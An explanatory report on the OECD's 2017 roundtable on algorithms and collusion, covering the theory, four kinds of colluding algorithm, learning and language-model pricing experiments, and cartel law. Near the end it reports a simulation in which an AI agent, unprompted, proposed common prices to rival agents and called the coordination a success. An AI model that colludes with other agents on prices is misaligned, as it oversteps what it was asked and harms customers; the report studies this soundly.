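# The OECD's 2017 Roundtable and Background Note on Algorithms and Collusion

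## The June 2017 roundtable and why speed can sustain collusion

On the morning of 23 June 2017, the Competition Committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, held a roundtable on pricing algorithms, the software that many sellers use to set prices automatically. Delegates discussed whether such software helps competing firms keep prices high without the kind of agreement that cartel law forbids. The roundtable was item 10 of the Committee's 127th meeting. According to the OECD's *Draft Agenda* (2017), it took up themes from a hearing on big data that the Committee had held on 29 and 30 November 2016.

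Professor Frédéric Jenny chaired the roundtable. The Committee invited three experts: Ariel Ezrachi, a competition lawyer at Oxford; Michal Gal, a law professor at the University of Haifa; and Avigdor Gal of the Technion in Israel, who explained the technology. Italy, Russia, Singapore, Ukraine, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union sent written submissions, as did the Business and Industry Advisory Committee (BIAC), which represents business at the OECD. Jenny closed by saying the subject was still "at a very exploratory stage", according to the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018).

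None of the documents should be taken as an agreed OECD position. Antonio Capobianco, Pedro Gonzaga and Anita Nyeső of the Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, wrote the background note, *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017). It carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not necessarily those of the OECD or its members. The *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) has a similar footnote, that it does not necessarily represent the Committee's consensus. The submissions give the views of the authorities that sent them, though the Secretariat condensed five of the eight, including the American one, for *Algorithms and Collusion - Summaries of Contributions* (2017).

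### What counts as collusion

Economists define collusion as an outcome in which competing firms coordinate and earn more than they would if each chose its best price given the others' prices. Competition law is mostly concerned with how firms reach that outcome. It prohibits anti-competitive agreements, and if firms arrive at the same high price without one, there is usually no infringement.

According to the OECD's background note, firms must do three things to collude, whether explicitly or tacitly. They have to settle on a common policy, monitor whether everyone keeps to it, and punish anyone who does not. Firms that collude explicitly do this through a written or oral agreement, while those that collude tacitly do it without one. For example, two petrol stations on the same road can each read the other's sign. Both may hold a high price for years without their managers ever speaking,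 because each expects the other to match a price cut within hours.

Lawyers call this second pattern conscious parallelism, and it is generally legal under cartel law. Some conduct falls in a grey area between conscious parallelism and an outright cartel, and courts have tried to cover it by defining "agreement" more broadly.

- In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, which the Supreme Court has described as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Parallel prices do not prove one. Courts also look for "plus factors", meaning further evidence that the firms did not act independently, such as messages revealing an intention to collude.
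- In the European Union, Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers agreements, which require a common will and some expression of it, and also "concerted practices". A concerted practice needs no agreement, but it does need direct or indirect contact through which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation.

Facilitating practices often supply the missing evidence. These are things firms do to make coordination easier, such as exchanging information about prices.

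The law still does not cover the "oligopoly problem". In a market with few sellers, each may see that its profits depend on how the others respond, and prices may drift towards the monopoly level without any contact between them. This harms customers as much as a cartel would. The American scholars Richard Posner and Donald Turner disagreed about such pricing in the 1960s. Posner wanted the legal concept of agreement to cover it, but Turner objected that these firms were choosing the best price given the facts of the market, as firms in a competitive industry do. Authorities have since dealt with the problem indirectly, by blocking mergers that would make coordination easier and, in some jurisdictions, by treating a group of firms as jointly dominant.

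The Background Note reports four arguments against the view that the problem is large, taken from a textbook by Richard Whish and David Bailey. First, rivals may be slow to respond to a price cut, or lack the capacity to, so cutting can be profitable. Second, oligopolists often differ in their costs, products and customers. Third, small competitors constrain them. Fourth, high profits attract new competitors. Pricing software most directly affects the first argument, because it can remove the delay in rivals' responses.

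### Which market conditions algorithms change

Economists have identified many conditions that make collusion more or less likely. Capobianco, Gonzaga and Nyeső considered eight of them and gave each a sign to show how algorithms affect the likelihood of collusion through that condition.

| Condition | Effect on the likelihood of collusion | Their reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of firms | Unclear | Many industries that rely on algorithms have few large firms, but software also makes it easier to coordinate among many |
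| Barriers to entry | Unclear | Incumbents can spot a newcomer early and buy or fight it, while online data makes entry cheaper |
| Market transparency | Raises it | Firms gather rivals' prices in real time, and those that do not risk falling behind |
| Frequency of interaction | Raises it | Firms can change prices as often as they like, and at once |
| Demand growth | None | Sellers' software does not directly change demand |
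| Demand fluctuations | None | As above |
| Innovation | Lowers it | Future collusive profits are worth less when a better product may upset the market |
| Cost differences | Lowers it | Low-cost firms gain little from colluding, and a common price is harder to find |

Two of the conditions in the table favor collusion, two hinder it, and the rest are unclear or neutral. The signs come from economic reasoning, not measurement, and the table doesn't weight the conditions against one another. The OECD background note acknowledges that the overall effect is hard to judge. It adds that differentiated products, unequal firms and strong buyers would obstruct collusion whatever software the sellers used.

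Even so, the background note suggests that transparency and speed may have changed more than the other factors. Its real-world example is the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when American stock indices collapsed and rebounded within 36 minutes after a fund's automated program began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. This is weak evidence that speed can sustain collusion. The crash shows that fast, transparent markets can malfunction, and prosecutors later charged a trader with manipulating prices during the episode, but it did not involve competitors working together to keep a price high. The argument about speed rests instead on the mathematics in the note's annex.

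### The retaliation lag

The annex compares what a firm earns by colluding for ever with what it earns by cheating once and taking the consequences. It needs six symbols:

- πM is the firm's yearly profit while collusion lasts.
- πD is its yearly profit while it undercuts the others and they have not yet responded.
- πC is its yearly profit once they have responded and everyone competes.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the firm marks down future money.
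- T is the time rivals need to detect the cut.
- L is the time they then need to react.

T + L is the retaliation lag. Discounted to the present, a profit of πM a year for ever is worth πM/r. A cheating firm earns πD until the lag runs out and πC from then on, which is worth

[πD(1 − e^(−r(T+L))) + πC e^(−r(T+L))] / r.

Collusion holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by r and rearranging gives the annex's condition:

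**πM ≥ πD − (πD − πC)e^(−r(T+L))**

The exponential term is the weight that the punishment carries in the firm's sums. With a very long lag it is close to zero, the right-hand side is close to πD, and cheating wins. As the lag shrinks the term rises towards one. At a lag of exactly zero the two πD terms cancel and what remains is

**πM ≥ πC**

So if rivals respond instantly, collusion holds whenever each firm earns at least as much from it as from competition. The number of firms no longer matters, because it affects only the size of πD relative to πM, and πD has dropped out of the condition. The risk that an innovation will disrupt the market no longer matters either, because it works like a higher r, and r no longer affects the condition.

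A worked example shows how much speed this takes. It is an illustration calculated here, and does not come from the annex. Suppose that n equal firms share a fixed profit, that a firm which undercuts takes all of it until the others respond, that punishment then leaves everyone with nothing, and that r is 10% a year. The condition becomes 1/n ≥ 1 − e^(−r(T+L)), or

**T + L ≤ −ln(1 − 1/n) / r**

| Number of firms | Longest lag at which collusion holds |
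| --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.9 years |
| 10 | 1.05 years |
| 100 | 37 days |
| 1,000 | 3.7 days |

Two firms could pass the test even if they repriced only once a year, so an algorithm adds nothing for them. A thousand firms would have to notice and respond to a price cut within four days, which is easy to imagine only with software. In the model, algorithms therefore matter in markets with many firms, where competition authorities have traditionally worried least about tacit collusion. *Algorithms and Collusion* makes this point when it says that algorithms might extend the oligopoly problem beyond oligopolies.

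But by these numbers, the test seems too easy to pass. A hundred firms need only respond within 37 days, and long before automation, sellers in many trades could learn of a price cut within a month. Yet the background note itself reports the common view that tacit collusion is rare outside markets with very few sellers. The choice of r may explain some of this mismatch. At 50% a year, which might suit a business unsure of surviving, the limit for a hundred firms falls to about a week. But it seems more likely that something other than slow retaliation kept those firms from colluding, and if so, faster retaliation would not remove it.

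The United States also said in its submission that rapid automated pricing probably reduces what a firm gains from "either discounting (in a free market) or defecting from collusive pricing". A seller that expects rivals to match every price cut within minutes has less reason to make one, whether or not it is colluding.

### Getting everyone in

The Background Note states that its assumptions are strong and that perfect transparency and instant retaliation may be hard to find in practice. It also points out that showing collusion can last does not show that it will happen. *Algorithms and Competition* (Capobianco and Gonzaga, 2017), an article published two months after the roundtable, similarly warns that firms in industries with many players may fail to coordinate despite their algorithms.

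The reason they give comes from *A simple model of imperfect competition*, by the game theorist Reinhard Selten (1973). In his model, firms first decide whether to join cartel talks, without knowing what the others will choose. Those that join can then set binding limits on their output, and finally every firm decides how much to sell. An outsider benefits from the high price the cartel maintains (the "cartel umbrella") without restricting its own sales. The more firms there are, the more attractive staying outside becomes compared with joining. The model's dividing line between few and many firms is five.

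A calculation with Selten's demand curve shows where that line comes from. If the monopoly profit is 100 and all n firms join the cartel, each gets 100/n. If one stays out and the rest still form a cartel, the outsider gets 25. With three firms, joining is better (33 against 25). With four, the two are equal, and with six, a firm earns 50% more by staying out than by joining (25 against 17).

Selten's model examines which firms would join a cartel, assuming that none can break the agreement once made, while the annex assumes that all firms are already colluding and examines which would cheat. Fast software is relevant to cheating, but only partly to the decision to join. If the cartel's members treated an outsider as a cheat and cut their prices at once, the outsider would no longer benefit from the cartel's high prices, and staying out would lose its appeal. Neither model establishes whether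 the members would do so at a cost to themselves.

The annex also does not explain how firms would arrive at a high price in the first place. The background note addresses that separately, by describing four kinds of algorithm that might lead them there. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) later offered another theoretical explanation. In its model, a firm that adopts an algorithm commits to a pricing strategy until the next update, and the market then converges on prices above the competitive level. Some collusion is inevitable in that model, but the model assumes that firms choose their algorithms strategically, and whether real sellers do so is an empirical question.

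### When fast reactions destroy collusion

A more damaging objection concerns speed itself. The annex assumes that rivals detect every cut after a time T and never mistake anything else for one. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) dropped that assumption in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* and obtained the opposite result.

In the model, two firms make the same product and choose how much to produce. Neither sees the other's output, but both see the market price, which depends on total output and random noise. To deter cheating, the firms must be ready to start a price war when the price falls below some level. Noise alone will sometimes push the price below that level, so the firms will sometimes lose profits to a price war even though neither cheated.

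When firms act more often, a cheat has less time to profit, which helps collusion. However, each decision about a price war then rests on less information, and that information is noisier. Two weeks of prices reveal more when judged together than when each week is judged separately, so firms that judge weekly make more mistakes for the same amount of deterrence. As the interval shrinks, the second effect outweighs the first. Needless price wars cancel out the gains from colluding and the firms' best attainable profit falls to the competitive level, so collusion works best at an intermediate speed.

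Collusion also fails if the firms act quickly but judge the data only a month at a time. A firm that sees a bad first week would cut its output to avoid a price war, and its rival, expecting this, would overproduce from the start. Side payments between the two firms do not solve the problem either.

The lysine cartel, which fixed the price of an animal-feed additive in the 1990s, ran into this sort of trouble. Its members first tried to keep to a target price, but the attempt failed because they could not tell who was responsible when the price dropped. They then had their trade association collect each company's sales every month, and any company that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. They made collusion work by identifying individual sellers and by slowing down.

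Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Maria Bigoni, Jan Potters and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran a similar game in the laboratory, with noisy information about prices, and varied how long players had to wait before changing their output. They found that quick reactions no longer helped players collude once monitoring was imperfect.

False alarms damage collusion much more than missed cheating does. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models a market in which a rival notices a price cut only with some probability, but never sees one that did not happen. Collusion still survives if the sellers are patient enough. With two firms and the profits of the worked example above, a seller must value next period's money at at least 50% of today's if rivals catch every cut, and at least 91% if they catch one in ten. Rapid repricing helps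 sellers meet this stiffer requirement because the next period is only minutes away.

How far the objection applies to online markets depends on what sellers can see. The impossibility result requires that firms observe only a signal of total supply, not what each rival did. This condition fails on a website where every seller posts a price that rivals' software can read. It comes closer to holding where discounts are private or prices vary by customer. At the roundtable, Michal Gal argued that algorithms are also better than people at telling a real deviation from an ordinary response to market changes, which would mean fewer false alarms. If that is right, the annex's conclusion about speed is strongest for standard goods sold at public prices and weakest where rivals cannot see much of the dealing.

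## Four kinds of algorithm that could help firms collude

The OECD's background note describes four kinds of algorithm that could help firms collude. They differ in which tasks of collusion they perform (settling on a common policy, monitoring it or punishing deviations) and in whether people must still agree.

| Kind | What goes in | What the program does | What comes out | Task it performs | Must people still agree? |
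| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Rivals' prices and the agreed price | Compares the two | The agreed price, or a price war if someone deviates | Monitoring and punishment | Yes |
| Parallel | Market data, or a leader's price | Applies a rule that competitors share, or copies the leader | Prices that move together | Keeping the common policy up to date | Yes if they share code; not necessarily if they share a supplier or follow a leader |
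| Signalling | Rivals' signals | Sends offers and revises them until all match | A common price | Settling on the policy | Not by talking, but someone must program the signals |
| Self-learning | Past prices and profits | Tries prices and shifts towards those that paid | Possibly a high price | Potentially all three | No |

### Monitoring algorithms

A monitoring algorithm enforces an agreement that people have already made. Suppose that five online shops agree to sell a television for $500. Each shop's program copies the other four prices from their websites every few minutes and compares them with $500. If one shop drops to $470, the others' programs cut their prices at once. Because cheating would gain a shop so little, the Background Note predicts that price wars between such programs will break out only by mistake. It quotes a report of a malfunction in which matching software drove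 the price of large televisions down to pennies, although nothing in the report suggests that those sellers were colluding.

Collecting the data may be the hardest step, especially offline. The background note describes a prototype that read petrol prices from phone camera images. In a test on 52 images, it found the price board in 92% of cases and read the prices correctly in 88% of those.

Many online retailers already collect such data. According to the OECD's summary of the roundtable discussion, the European Commission said its e-commerce inquiry had found that half of retailers tracked competitors' online prices. About 70% of those used software to do so, and a large majority (presumably of those with tracking software) also used software to adjust their own prices in response. The inquiry's final report similarly found that a majority tracked rivals' prices and that two thirds of those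 used programs to adjust their own. By either account, at least about a third of retailers could monitor rivals' prices automatically. This does not show that they colluded, because a shop that wants to undercut its rivals needs the same data.

Manufacturers can use the software too. The inquiry found that they could spot within seconds a retailer selling below the recommended price, and Russia's delegation told the roundtable that this use worried it most.

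### Parallel algorithms

When costs and demand change constantly, a cartel has to keep renegotiating its prices, and every call or email may become evidence. Competitors can avoid this by letting software move their prices together, most simply by sharing the pricing code.

The Amazon poster cases are the standard example. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's marketplace, with fixing prices between September 2013 and January 2014. Topkins and other sellers had designed and shared pricing algorithms, which they programmed to follow their agreement. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority worked closely with the Americans on a case about posters sold on Amazon's British site, in which the parties used a price-matching algorithm to implement, monitor and enforce their agreement.

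In both cases, people agreed first and the software carried out what they had agreed. The American case depended on the agreement to use the algorithms jointly, since pricing by algorithm is not illegal in itself. In their roundtable paper, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Ezrachi and Stucke (2017) called this kind of collusion "unremarkable" from a legal and policy perspective. The OECD knew of no other case of algorithmic collusion that had led to a criminal prosecution, so its one good example did not involve the problem that worried it most.

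Sellers may not need to exchange anything if they buy pricing software from the same company. Lawyers call this arrangement hub and spoke, with the supplier as the hub. At the roundtable, Ezrachi imagined a supplier that advertises the best pricing algorithm available. Each seller has its own good reason to buy it and knows that its competitors use it. One program could then set prices for much of an industry without any conspiracy. This possibility later became important in American cases about software for pricing rental housing.

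Following a leader requires even less contact. If a small petrol station programs its price to match a larger one's within seconds, the larger station can't win customers by cutting its price and doesn't lose them to the smaller station by raising it, so it effectively sets the price for both. This arrangement can fail because the follower could earn more in the short run by charging slightly less than the leader.

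The Background Note compares this to tit-for-tat, the rule of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. Every program played all the others and a copy of itself. Tit-for-tat won, even though the entrants had not communicated.

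This is weak evidence about markets. Axelrod's players had only two moves, one of them clearly cooperative, and each knew exactly what its single opponent had done. A seller chooses among hundreds of prices, none of them clearly cooperative. With five sellers, a copying rule must also specify whom to copy, and a price cut that punishes one rival also hurts the other three. Tit-for-tat's success also depended on which programs the other entrants submitted.

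### Signalling algorithms

A firm can propose a price increase to its competitors without talking to them, by raising its own price. If they don't follow, it loses sales until it lowers its price again, so each firm would rather wait for another to go first.

Software could let a firm invite its rivals to raise prices at almost no cost in lost sales. For example, a shop could raise a price from $20 to $25 at 3:00 a.m. and restore it at 3:02. Few customers would see the change, but rivals' software would detect it. A rival could accept by showing $25 for two minutes, or counter with $23. Once all the programs show the same price, they adopt it for the daytime. If the shop normally takes a thousandth of its daily orders in those two minutes, the offer risks only that share of a day's sales.

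The OECD background note suggested night-time signals as a possibility and gave no example of a firm using them. Because such an offer costs a shop little, it is also easy to make insincerely. A shop could signal $25 at night and charge $19 in the morning, and the other sellers would still need to detect and punish the lower price.

The Background Note's real-world example predates modern pricing software. In the early 1990s, American airlines sent their fares every day to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, a clearing house that passed them on to travel agents, reservation systems and the airlines themselves. Each fare carried a first ticket date, the earliest day anyone could buy it. According to the Department of Justice, airlines used these dates to announce increases many weeks in advance. If the other airlines matched the increase, they all raised their fares when the date arrived.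 Some airlines also used fare codes and footnotes to link one route with another and bargain over several markets at once.

The Department settled the case in 1994 because explicit coordination would have been very hard to prove. The airlines agreed to publish only fares that were on sale at the time and to stop announcing most increases in advance, except where early notice could help consumers. The case is fairly good evidence that competitors can negotiate in detail through published prices if they can exchange data quickly. It is weaker evidence about algorithms, since people devised the signals.

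### The conjecture about self-learning algorithms

A self-learning algorithm needs only a goal, such as maximum profit, and some way to observe the results of its prices. Capobianco, Gonzaga and Nyeső conjectured that such programs could reach a cooperative outcome through rapid trial and error, and might even find the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit. They called this "virtual collusion", meaning that the firms would in substance collude, but without messages or a signalling scheme for an authority to find. If the firms used deep learning, whose inner workings are hard to interpret, their managers might not know about the collusion.

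The OECD had little evidence that learning algorithms could collude. The studies it cited tested programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, not in markets. Its Background Note said it was unclear how learning algorithms would reach a collusive outcome, and that there was "still no empirical evidence" of how algorithms affected prices in real markets. The OECD also knew of no case in which software had learned to collude by itself.

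### Experiments with Q-learning

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested the conjecture with Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. In their main experiment, two simulated firms sold similar products and simultaneously chose from 15 possible prices. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.

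A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each price it might charge. Here the situation, or state, was the pair of prices from the previous period, which gives 225 rows. The cell Q(s, a) holds an estimate of present and future profit from charging price a in state s. After each period, the program updates the cell it has just used:

**new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]**

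In this formula, π is the profit just earned and s′ is the new state. The last term is the highest estimate in that state's row multiplied by δ (0.95), the weight given to the next period. The learning rate α (0.15) determines how far one result moves the old estimate. The program often picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

Because each row records the rival's last price, the program can respond to a price cut. But nobody told it to, and the two programs could not communicate.

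Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment. Prices typically settled somewhat below the monopoly level, and the firms captured about 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have earned. Collusion weakened with three or four firms but remained substantial. They then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and both prices gradually returned to their earlier level. They interpreted this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. Evidence of punishment matters to economists because prices can also be high when sellers simply fail to find their best strategy.

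The most practical objection is that learning took hundreds of thousands of periods. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 34 years to complete 300,000 periods, and one that changed them every minute would need about seven months. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes exploration in these simulations as a "costless pre-game", but real firms would lose money while their programs experimented. Firms also may not use Q-learning at all. A survey, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), found little evidence that it is widespread in real pricing, and cited work in which enough exploration eliminated the collusion.

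A deeper objection is that the programs may not be colluding. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) separates studies in which programs learn strategies like tit-for-tat from those in which statistical mistakes produce the high prices. Some programs that could not punish anyone have reached high prices, which suggests that mistakes alone can produce them.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the punishment explanation directly. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched off learning, and examined the results. The high prices reappeared, on average 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. So did the reaction to a price cut. But three other findings are hard to square with punishment:

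- When the researchers forced one program to raise its price, the rival cut its own in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after a price cut.
- When they paired programs from different training runs, the increase over the competitive price shrank by 80%.
- The one-period cut in Calvano and colleagues' test was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible deviation raised profit by 17.5% on average.

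So cheating would have been profitable despite the threat of retaliation, and prices stayed high because the programs had not found the better strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute Calvano and colleagues' report that about half of the original sessions ended in an equilibrium. Programs that keep learning can also partly rebuild coordination with a new partner. But if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's result holds more widely, a competitor that looks for a profitable price cut should often be able to find one.

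Customers pay the high price whether or not a punishment scheme supports it, and other recent work suggests such prices could be fairly common. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which any number of Q-learning firms can lock in high prices, and a minimum probability that they will. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines a simpler and more realistic method, in which firms try random prices, estimate demand with a flawed model, and then charge the price that is optimal under that model. If the firms start with similar prices, all their prices end up above the competitive level. Simulations based on real rental markets gave similar results.

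One such flaw, which Calvano and colleagues also mention, is ignoring competitors. If two sellers happen to raise their prices together, neither loses many customers to the other. Each may then conclude that its customers hardly care about price, and raise its price again.

### German petrol stations

The best-known market evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly. Most of the changes came around the time the software spread. Stations that choose to buy the software may differ from those that don't. For instance, their managers may expect demand to grow. To isolate the software's effect, they therefore used adoption decisions made at the brands'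 headquarters, which should depend less on conditions at any one station.

In the working-paper version, Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted, but rose by 28% when both did.

This pattern is more informative than the size of the increase. It suggests that the software weakened competition when rivals used similar software, because better demand forecasting alone should also have helped stations without competitors and stations that adopted the software when their rivals had not. But the researchers had to infer who used the software and could not see how it worked. The programs may have learned to keep prices high, or their designers may have programmed them to follow rivals' prices. A shared supplier could also have contributed. Petrol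 is a standard product with publicly posted prices, so the effect might well be smaller in other markets.

Other evidence is mixed. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites findings that pricing software can make rents fall faster in a downturn, and theoretical work in which better forecasts tempt cartel members to cheat when they expect high demand. In 2023, BIAC observed that the number of enforcement cases had not grown significantly since the 2017 roundtable.

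### Language models as price setters

Large language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two sellers run by OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each period, each seller received the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier periods, along with the notes it had written in the previous period. Each was instructed to maximize long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation, and the sellers could communicate only through their prices.

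The researchers did 21 runs of 300 periods with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated the importance of profit, while the other stated that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The average price with the second prompt was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Prices were higher with the first, and total profits were close to those of a monopoly.

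To find out why, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The seller then charged substantially more than it had without the change, so concern about price wars seems to be part of the cause. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the prompt that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, roughly 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price.

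These markets were simple, and the two sellers used the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports what happened when sellers based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source model, differed from one another or when there were more of them. "Patient" sellers had instructions to maximize profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
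| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient seller and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

The last three rows are hard to reconcile with the OECD annex, in which the number of firms stops mattering once retaliation is instant. Three sellers charged even higher prices than two did, but five did not sustain collusion during the experiment, though they might have with more time.

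How a firm sets up its model also makes a difference. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a harsher market, where two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Most standard learning algorithms ended up near the competitive price, although those that learned only from their own results typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. Language models that saw the full price history and set a new price every period could keep prices high. When two competing models instead received only a summary and chose a range of prices for the next 25 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level.

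Most of these experiments prevented the sellers from talking to each other. Sellers that can talk may collude more directly. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported on a simulated vending-machine business run by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts that the model proposed common price levels to rival agents and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked". This doesn't fit neatly into any of the OECD's four kinds, because the model made its offer in plain language, as a member of an old-fashioned cartel might, but did so on its own initiative.

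## Whether cartel law reaches collusion by algorithm

Whether cartel law applies depends mainly on whether the firms agreed to anything, a distinction Capobianco, Gonzaga and Nyeső (2017) drew in the background note. Authorities can apply the ordinary rules against cartels when firms use software to carry out an agreement, but not when each firm's software arrives at a high price without any contact between the firms, however much customers pay.

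The note left open whether programs that rapidly adjust their prices to one another until the prices converge have, in effect, negotiated an agreement. It also left open who would be liable if a program rather than a person chose the prices.

### Software that carries out an agreement

The delegations treated this as the easy case. In the British part of the Amazon poster case, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined one seller more than £160,000, and its managing director was banned from serving as a company director for five years, according to the UK's submission to the OECD. Using software may even increase the penalty. The European Commission can raise a fine when firms "rigorously" implemented their agreement, and the EU's submission gives automated price monitoring as a possible example.

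Firms can also coordinate by passing data through a third party. Ukraine told the OECD that in 2015 its competition authority considered a case against the Auchan, Billa and Metro retail chains in Kyiv and a subsidiary of the market research firm ACNielsen. The chains received figures on one another's internal performance that they couldn't have obtained from public sources. The OECD's summaries of the submissions add that the data was many times more detailed and frequent than the chains needed to assess the market. The authority concluded that the exchange had helped the chains coordinate their prices, product ranges and terms for suppliers. As Ukraine described it, the case concerned the exchange of data, not pricing software.

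In its submission to the OECD, Italy described a case in which nine insurers gave details of their products to a consultancy, Iama, which compiled and circulated them. A lower court found no infringement because the information was public. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, disagreed because the companies could not have collected the same data from the market in such a complete and comparable form. Italy suggested that this reasoning might apply to sellers who exchange prices in real time through one developer's software. If so, a shop that copies prices from its rivals' websites would face less legal risk than shops that all feed their prices to the same supplier.

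Russia was more concerned about manufacturers controlling their resellers. Its Federal Antimonopoly Service (FAS) divided pricing software into four classes, as it explained in its submission to the OECD:

- programs that collect and analyse competitors' prices
- programs that calculate prices from data the user uploads
- programs that collect competitors' prices and set the user's own prices automatically
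- programs that check resellers' prices against a recommended or minimum price.

The FAS worried most about the last two. In 2017 it carried out dawn raids on three electronics suppliers, including LG and Philips, after complaints that they were acting in concert. According to FAS Russia's *Andrey Tsyganov shared the FAS enforcement experience in software algorithms with OECD* (2017), the agency's deputy head also raised possible collusion among the producers. In 2018 the FAS investigated a more limited case, in which LG's sales managers had used reports from monitoring software to ask distributors to raise smartphone prices to the recommended level, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Antitrust concerns arising from big data and pricing software in Russia* (2019). This is fairly good evidence that software helps a manufacturer police its resellers, but weak evidence about tacit collusion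 between rivals.

### Many firms, one pricing service

One question at the roundtable was how cartel law applies to competitors that buy their pricing from the same company. American law can treat this as a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, but only with evidence of a "rim", meaning a common understanding among the competitors themselves. According to the American submission to the OECD, if firms separately agreed to use a platform's algorithm on the common understanding that all their competitors would use it too, that could prove an illegal agreement even if they never spoke to each other. If they bought the same software without knowing that the others had, they would probably not be liable, even if it aligned their prices.

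These examples leave out a firm that knows its rivals use the software but has its own reasons to buy it. Frédéric Jenny, the Chair, asked the American delegation about a similar case, in which companies rely on a service provider to maximize their profits by looking at what competitors are doing. According to the OECD's summary of the discussion, the Department of Justice answered that courts have generally treated such arrangements as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", the Supreme Court's phrase for an agreement. Investigators might look for documents from the time showing that a company knew a competitor was using the same or a similar algorithm. The Department added that it had no information on how many cases would fall into the supposed gap.

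Ezrachi thought the law might still have a gap, and he used the example of the supplier with the best pricing algorithm to illustrate this. He argued that the law was designed for human decision-making, not for an environment driven by algorithms.

The Department's answer seems narrower than it first appears. Documents could show that Ezrachi's firms knew what their rivals were doing, but that is different from committing to do it together. Michal Gal's *Algorithmic-facilitated Coordination* (2017) describes a rule that prevents courts from inferring an illegal agreement where each firm's choice was in its own interest whether or not the others did the same. A firm that would have bought the best software anyway could rely on that rule, but it would have more difficulty if the software were worth buying only because its competitors had it.

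EU law may reach further. In the Eturas case, several Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system. The system's administrator sent some of them a message proposing to cap discounts at 3%, after which agencies had to take extra technical steps to offer more. The European Court of Justice held that this would be a concerted practice if the agencies were aware of the message. The EU delegation also suggested that competitors who hand their pricing decisions to the same outside company would raise concerns under Article 101, as competitors who sell through a common agent do. It did not mention any need to show a separate understanding among them.

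### When a price is also a message

A more radical solution would be to treat tacit collusion itself as an agreement. Posner originally argued that a firm makes an offer by raising its price, and the others accept by raising theirs. Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, revived the idea in 2013. He argued that the line between explicit and tacit collusion is blurred and that the term "agreement" is broad enough to cover both. On this view, two programs have bargained if they respond to each other's prices hundreds of times and then settle on a high one.

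Posner himself later warned against a wider definition. The EU's submission urges caution because a new rule would have to require firms to set their prices without regard to market prices, and authorities would have to enforce it without becoming price regulators. For example, if a court ordered a petrol station to stop matching its rival's increases, the court would have to tell the station what it could charge. Kaplow replies that severe penalties would make firms comply. Gal objects that penalties would give firms a reason to obey the rule, but firms still wouldn't know what it forbids.

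Authorities could instead treat only certain price changes as communication. In a 2016 container shipping case, the EU took the view that companies could raise competition concerns by announcing tentative price increases in press releases. It said coded messages between pricing algorithms would do so too. It was much less sure about programs that only watch each other's prices and learn to "decode" the strategy behind them. EU law lets firms adapt intelligently to what competitors do, and the EU delegation thought it "not obvious" that better tools for observing prices would turn such adaptation into communication, though it did not rule out that more novel interactions could qualify. At the roundtable, the Commission said new types of communication through algorithms could perhaps turn tacit collusion into explicit collusion.

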